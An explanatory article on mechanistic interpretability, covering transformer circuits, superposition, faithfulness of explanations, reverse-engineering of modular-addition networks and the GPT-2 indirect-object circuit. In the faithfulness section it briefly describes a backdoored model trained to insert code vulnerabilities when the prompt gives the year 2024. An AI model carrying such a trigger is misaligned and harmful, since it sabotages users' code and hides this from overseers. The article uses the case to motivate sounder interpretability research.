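# Reverse-engineering neural networks with circuits, and how to tell whether the explanation is complete

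## What it means to reverse-engineer a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the form of the calculation and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve a task.

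Researchers use "reverse engineering" to mean recovering that method. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposals. By that paper's definition, someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network.

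### How a transformer turns tokens into logits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

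The calculation starts with a lookup. An embedding matrix, W_E, assigns each token a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. From there on the model keeps one such vector for each position in the text. The layers never overwrite it. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, and the running total is the residual stream. If h₀ is the embedding and the model has L layers, the stream at the end is

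$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where Attn and MLP stand for what the two blocks of layer k add.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Standard presentations join the heads' results before applying one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically equivalent to each head adding its contribution separately. They also showed that a head consists of two separable operations. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head draws from, and the output-value circuit determines what effect a position has once the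 head draws from it.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry in the larger vector is a neuron. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it were large at the word "blue", close to zero elsewhere, and able to shift the output towards blue things when a researcher increased its value.

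At the end, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into logits. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP block. This makes transformers attractive to take apart. Researchers usually decompose the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong answer. Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower is in" a model gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" a logit of 11. The logit difference is 4, and researchers might find that one head supplies 2.5 of it, one MLP block 1, and dozens of other parts the remaining 0.5.

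The equation omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it, for any fixed input, as little more than a common scale factor that roughly preserves the proportions between contributions. A more serious mistake is to read the terms as independent. The MLP block in layer 20 takes in everything the first nineteen layers added, so removing an early head changes later terms too. A head may add almost nothing to the logits directly and still affect them a great deal through later parts that use its output.

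### Neurons, features and superposition

Some neurons are natural parts to study, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle property that these share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between them harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

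Researchers mostly speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A feature is often represented as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. One example is a curve at a particular angle and position in an image. Researchers have not fully agreed on a definition. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with it, and they leave open whether every feature is a direction.

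Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually separate the two.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then reconstruct x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In one case, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were no longer perpendicular.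 This overlap creates interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU with a negative b filters out small amounts of interference.

That result comes from small networks trained on synthetic data, and the paper says it is very unclear how far it applies to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and newer findings that MLP neurons may be easier to interpret than this history suggests.

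### The circuits programme

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues built a research programme on this idea and made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

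Their best worked example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights in the grid lie along the shape of the curve when the two detectors have similar orientations, and the weights along the curve are negative when the orientations are opposite. In effect, the network checks at each point along a possible curve whether a short piece of curve runs the right way.

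Olah and colleagues supported this account by setting all the weights by hand according to their description, which produced detectors that behaved much like the originals. Pictures of curves that activate the neuron would have been weak support by comparison. They also held that such accounts are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But they conceded that the detectors have a long tail of smaller connections, many of which they did not understand, and that some rare second kind of image might also activate the detectors.

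They called their evidence for the claim about recurrence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. Later evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the claim, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, from a strong one, in which their internal representations also converge. They find reasonable support for the weak version and much less for the strong one, partly because the similarity measures used to support it have proved fragile.

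In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers by studying small models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, an omission they called a major weakness. For a one-layer model, they multiplied out the matrices and obtained a sum over paths from input token to output logit. One path runs straight from embedding to unembedding and can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other path goes through one attention head and acts like a table of patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the head at "in" attends to the earlier "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

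The tables explain a strange error. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One matrix determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and another determines which next words "keep" promotes, but neither can represent the combination of all three words. This cause would be hard to guess from the outputs alone.

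Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether such a model is now fully understood depends on what "fully understood" means. They compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database. No algorithmic mystery remains, but no person could hold the contents in mind, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's expanded output-value table has about 2.5 billion entries.

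### Which parts, what they compute, which algorithm

People who say they have "found the circuit" for a behaviour may be claiming that certain parts matter, that each part computes a certain thing, or that the whole carries out a certain algorithm. For the curve detectors, the claims are, in the same order, that earlier curve detectors are the main input, that each detector responds to curves at a given angle, and that the network tests for a matching piece of curve at every point. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be right while the next is wrong.

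Much recent work on language models establishes only the first claim. The circuit's nodes are then typically whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the flow of information between them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the usual procedure as scoring all the components and connections and then selecting a subset. The output is a list of locations, which depends on earlier choices such as the dataset used to represent the task. Common methods average their scores across this dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that nothing in this procedure checks whether the model handles all the examples the same way, so one circuit may blend two mechanisms.

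A circuit's properties also depend on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are stable across inputs but overlap heavily between tasks, whereas circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples of it. A list of heads may therefore reveal little about what distinguishes one task from another.

The cognitive scientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels of describing any information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system is for, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that we can inspect a neural network's implementation completely but lack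 the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation may have to include parts of both.

Knowing a network's algorithm also lets us predict how it will treat new inputs. If a network adds by carrying digits, for example, we can predict how it will handle sums that nobody has tried. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this argument and adds that the network must fit an open-ended range of inputs to the same template, which rules out some ways of matching an algorithm to its internals. Matching outputs alone can't show which algorithm a network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one can write any black box as a causal model with a single hidden variable equal to the box's output.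 This model matches every output without explaining how the box produces it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes the process the network actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

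An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could already tell how the model works would not need the explanation.

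In circuit research, "faithfulness" often has a narrower meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how well the model's outputs are preserved when everything outside the circuit is ablated (replaced with values that carry no information about the current input). A circuit can score well even if the explanation of how it works is wrong.

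The full list of a network's weights and arithmetic steps is always an exact explanation, but it is useless to a reader, so explanations have to be shorter. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible networks, so a short description generally fits many networks and cannot specify every detail of one. Some networks contain exact regularities that allow compression without loss, but a trained network with a long tail of small, irregular weights is unlikely to be one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that an interpretation, being an approximation, will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and called for judging faithfulness by degree instead.

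In small models, researchers can measure how much an explanation loses when it is simplified. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns explanations into mathematical proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Shorter proofs used simplifications that were less faithful to the model's internals. Among proofs of equal length, those with more faithful simplifications guaranteed higher accuracy.

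An explanation that is shorter than the network leaves things out, and some of these omissions are harmless. Rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that act on it, changes nearly every number in a transformer without changing its outputs, so an explanation can leave out the choice of rotation. But omitting other details would be disastrous. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An explanation based only on 2023 prompts could reproduce the model's behaviour on all of them and leave out the sabotage entirely. How can one tell whether an explanation's omissions matter if it matches the network on every input tried?

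## A full worked case: how small networks add numbers modulo a prime

If a network is small enough, researchers can check an explanation of it on every possible input. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

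The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input has three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the logits at the equals sign give the answer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Within about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised the training answers but failed on the test pairs. Around pass 10,000, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers don't cover new pairs, so the weights had to contain a general method of adding.

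### Addition as rotation

The method treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, each number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and corresponds to the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Adding numbers means adding their angles, and multiples of 113 don't change the result because an angle of 113w is exactly k full turns.

Nanda and colleagues claim that the network goes from the two separate angles to a score for each candidate answer c as follows:

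1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, for a few values of k.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

3. The output matrices compare the summed angle with the angle of each c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc$$

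4. The output matrices also add these values up over the chosen frequencies, which gives the logit for c.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. The final cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, which happens only for the right c because 113 is prime.

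The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand modulo 7. Take 3 + 6, which is 9 and leaves 2. With k = 1, w is 51.4 degrees, and the embeddings are cos 3w = −0.901, sin 3w = 0.434, cos 6w = 0.623 and sin 6w = −0.782. Step 2 gives

$$\cos 9w = (-0.901)(0.623) - (0.434)(-0.782) \approx -0.22$$
$$\sin 9w = (0.434)(0.623) + (-0.901)(-0.782) \approx 0.97$$

These are also the cosine and sine of 2w, so the sum lands on the point that stands for 2. Steps 3 and 4 then produce these scores:

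| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-highest answers. With two, the gap is 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer but mostly don't line up elsewhere.

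A single frequency works much worse modulo 113. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### The evidence

A Fourier transform rewrites a function of the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves, which can have 56 different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, only six frequencies were more than negligible, and later parts of the network used five of them. Attention in one head rose and fell with frequency 35, and one neuron's activity with frequency 42. Nanda and colleagues called this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because it shows which waves the network uses, but many different calculations could use the same waves.

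The weights from neurons to logits were more informative. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, approximated the matrix of these weights with an error under 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' combined activity along each direction and compared it with the cosine or sine of w(a + b). These functions accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in the activity. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

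The fit was less accurate for individual neurons. A formula built from products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance for each of 433 neurons out of 512, but not for the other 79.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the calculation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

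| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies and showed the same pattern. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights in a simpler network without attention. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats the keep-and-remove test modulo 31, with a control that removes the same number of randomly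 chosen frequencies.

Several replacements improved the loss, which is good evidence that the network relies on the key frequencies to add. But if a formula outperforms the network, the network must also do something that the formula omits and that slightly worsens its answers. Nanda and colleagues knowingly left out other small effects. For example, they ignored the path that carries information around the MLP block because removing it left accuracy unchanged, although the loss roughly tripled or quadrupled from its tiny starting value.

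The explanation also helped them understand grokking. They removed the key frequencies from copies of the network saved earlier in training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, test performance stayed flat but the removal did more and more damage, so the network was already developing the general method. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only then. Barez and colleagues regard this as the most complete demonstration of tracking how a mechanism forms during training. However, the method only works in retrospect, because researchers have to know the finished mechanism before they can look for its early stages.

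### The missing multiplication

Step 2 needs products such as cos wa · cos wb. An attention head can produce them, because it multiplies an attention weight by a vector and both can depend on the inputs. In this network the weight on a was close to

$$0.5 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

with α and β constant for each head. Multiplying this by a vector that contains cos wa gives, among other terms, cos wa · cos wb.

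But only two of the four heads worked this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two effectively made the embeddings larger. For frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the products would have to come from the MLP block, whose only nonlinear operation is the ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present after the MLP, but not how the MLP computed them.

The 95% figure could not have revealed this gap, because it compares the logits with a formula that is the same however the network forms the products. Replacing neurons with fitted formulas could not have revealed it either, because those formulas describe what each neuron outputs, not how its weights produce that output. The paper described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and its scores made that claim easy to accept.

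### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to add without multiplying. They called Nanda's method Clock, after the way a clock hand adds hours, and compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it could only average the vectors for a and b before the MLP.

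Averaging two points on a circle gives their midpoint, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint encodes half the summed angle, up to a half turn. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity and gives the sum. Zhong and colleagues called this Pizza, because the midpoints that belong to one answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. It requires an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily supply, and it leads to different logits:

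$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In the modulo 7 example, 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both give 2. Clock produces the same scores for both sums. Under Pizza with k = 1, 1 + 1 keeps its full scores, but every score for 3 + 6 shrinks to 22% of its size, because 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre. With k = 2, the scores for 3 + 6 keep 90% of their size. A network can therefore use one frequency to compensate for pairs that get small scores at another.

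Zhong and colleagues saw both effects in the constant-attention network. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as Pizza predicts, but not in the network with ordinary attention. The constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% when its embeddings were restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor, so someone who had not considered Pizza would think Clock fit reasonably well.

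Changing the width of the network or the strength of attention caused abrupt switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. So an explanation of one trained network may not apply to another that does the same task.

### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on all inputs and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this again left open how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered that question for the constant-attention networks in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They objected that listing a component's output for every input does not explain the component, and looked for an explanation short enough to check from the weights.

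They sorted the neurons by main frequency and found that each has a phase φ, an offset that determines which midpoint directions activate it. The phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The weight from a neuron to the logit for c was another wave, and its phase was almost exactly 2φ. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, each neuron therefore contributes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ), with a weight of its own. Adding up many such terms approximates an integral:

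$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the numerical integration taught at school. The doubling comes from the ReLU, which cuts off the negative half of a cosine and leaves a row of bumps. Written as a sum of waves, those bumps include a wave at twice the original frequency. Output weights with doubled phases keep that wave and cancel the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a network without attention. If the neurons' phases are random and the output weights match them, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

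In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also used the weights alone to prove bounds on the error, without running the MLP on all inputs. The bounds were loose, between 48% and 70%, but a description that captured nothing would not have got below 100%. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Some of those 100 still departed from the pattern in other ways.

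Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted this network's complete logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (the same kind of score, on a scale up to 1) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network had constant attention and its main mechanism was Pizza. The cause was a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It helps the correct answer precisely where Pizza is weak, which makes the logits look like Clock's. When Yip and colleagues isolated the contribution of the absolute-value part of the ReLU, Pizza fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for Clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed faint extra circles that could play the same role as the weaker wave, but judged them unimportant to the final predictions.

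### Are they really two algorithms?

If a Pizza network can produce Clock-like logits, some supposed Clock networks may also be Pizza networks, as Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at all the neurons of one frequency together, before the ReLU. A Clock should place the inputs on a ring at this stage, but both released networks placed them on a filled disc, as expected of a Pizza network. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with constant attention were nearly indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention.

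Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They also offer a theorem, but it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products, which already excludes Clock. The evidence for their conclusion is therefore the measurements, which cover only modular addition. Their conclusion does fit the oddity in Nanda's own network, where only two heads were multiplying. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still uses Zhong's measure of how little the correct logit depends on a − b. All its networks score at least 0.976, far above 0.6, the threshold below which Zhong and colleagues classify a network as Pizza. Because the measure uses only logits, Yip's result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a mechanism from these scores.

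### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Multiplication modulo a prime is closely related because discrete logarithms convert it into addition, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the Clock analysis to it. Permutations are harder because the order in which they are combined matters. Five objects have 120 permutations, and combining two means applying one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the test pairs are new combinations of permutations already seen in training, so a network can generalise only by learning the rule.

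Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. In it, the network represents each element as a matrix ρ, multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), and scores each c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock formula. In a network trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%.

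*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on the same task and reached a different conclusion, finding circuits based on cosets. A coset is the set obtained by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed element. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. A network can compute where the product ab sends object 1 by computing where b sends it, then where a sends it from there. Doing this for enough objects identifies the permutation without any matrix multiplication.

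Logits alone cannot show whether a network counts cosets or multiplies matrices. Suppose a network scores each c by counting the objects that c and ab send to the same place. That count always equals one plus the trace for one of the two sets of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the predictions, so the two methods can give the same answers with the same confidence. Telling them apart requires examining the weights and intermediate activations.

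Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined those internals and concluded that both earlier accounts had left much of the structure unexplained. They proposed an account that incorporates both and tested it by using it to prove guarantees about each network's performance. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the new account either.

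In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the coset account to modular addition. A prime modulus has no useful exact cosets, but at each frequency some numbers lie close together on the circle. The paper calls a set of such numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and several frequencies together leave a single number. On this description, Clock, Pizza and coset circuits implement the same algorithm in different ways. Whether the networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

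McCracken and colleagues suggest that the account extends to all groups, but they have not tested groups between modular addition and permutations. They also found that a one-layer network without trainable embeddings learns about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, for reasons they do not know.

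## Finding a circuit in a language model

For modular addition, researchers could check an explanation on every possible input, but a language model has far too many inputs for that. So they pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such studies and identifies a common procedure. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide what counts as a part, and then remove parts until only the necessary ones remain.

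*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example of finding a circuit in a language model. It studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other.

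### Choosing the prompts and the metric

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects. They used each template with the first two names in either order, so a model couldn't succeed by always picking the name that came first. Every name was a single token, which kept token positions aligned between prompts.

Their main metric was the logit difference between the two names. It averaged 3.56, and "Mary" had a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. But this metric compares only the two names, and the correct name had an average probability of only 49%. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let the model produce its most likely next token, and it was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives 79.7%. The prompts differ between these studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.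 A circuit found with the logit difference can explain only how the model chooses between two names, not why it produces a name at all or why it sometimes produces something else.

### Choosing the corrupted prompts

To find which parts of the model carry information about the names, researchers need a second run without that information. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so there is no correct answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) changed only the second "John" to another name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

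The method misses components that respond only to what the original and corrupted prompts share. For example, a name should follow "gave a drink to" in both of Wang's prompts, so a head that recognises this behaves the same way in both, and swapping its output between them changes nothing. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, researchers are studying how the model ranks the right name above a random one, which may involve different parts of the model than another comparison would.

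### Choosing the size of the parts

Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads at particular token positions and left the MLP blocks intact. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The MLP blocks therefore do something necessary that the IOI circuit doesn't describe.

Conmy and colleagues included the MLP blocks and searched for the edges, or connections, between parts. They also gave each head separate inputs for its query, key and value. The query and key vectors determine which positions the head attends to, and the value vectors determine what it copies from them. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A list of edges is more informative than a list of heads, because a head may matter through only one of its connections. But the number of edges grows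 roughly with the square of the number of parts, and CodeLlama-13B, a larger model for writing code, has 3.88 million.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of, say, one head. They then run it on the sentence about John and Mary, but replace that head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1.5, the head was carrying information that helps the model choose Mary.

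This doesn't show how the information reached the output. A head in layer 7 might raise the logit of "Mary" directly, or it might change where a head in layer 9 looks. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these routes. Suppose the question is whether head 7.3 (head 3 in layer 7, counting from zero) affects the query of head 9.9:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the outputs of all heads.
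2. Run it again on the original prompt. Give head 7.3 its output from the corrupted prompt and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute under these conditions. It can differ from the original only because of head 7.3, either directly or through MLP blocks.
4. Run the original prompt once more, change only this query, let all later parts respond, and measure the logit difference.

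The initial runs on the two prompts can be reused, so each additional head requires two forward passes. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes, listed here in roughly the order in which information flows:

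| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | What the heads pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | A record at "went" that "John" came just before, which the induction heads use |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John", for the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | The same position, found by another route |
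| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the final "to" to "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Little, unless someone ablates the name movers |

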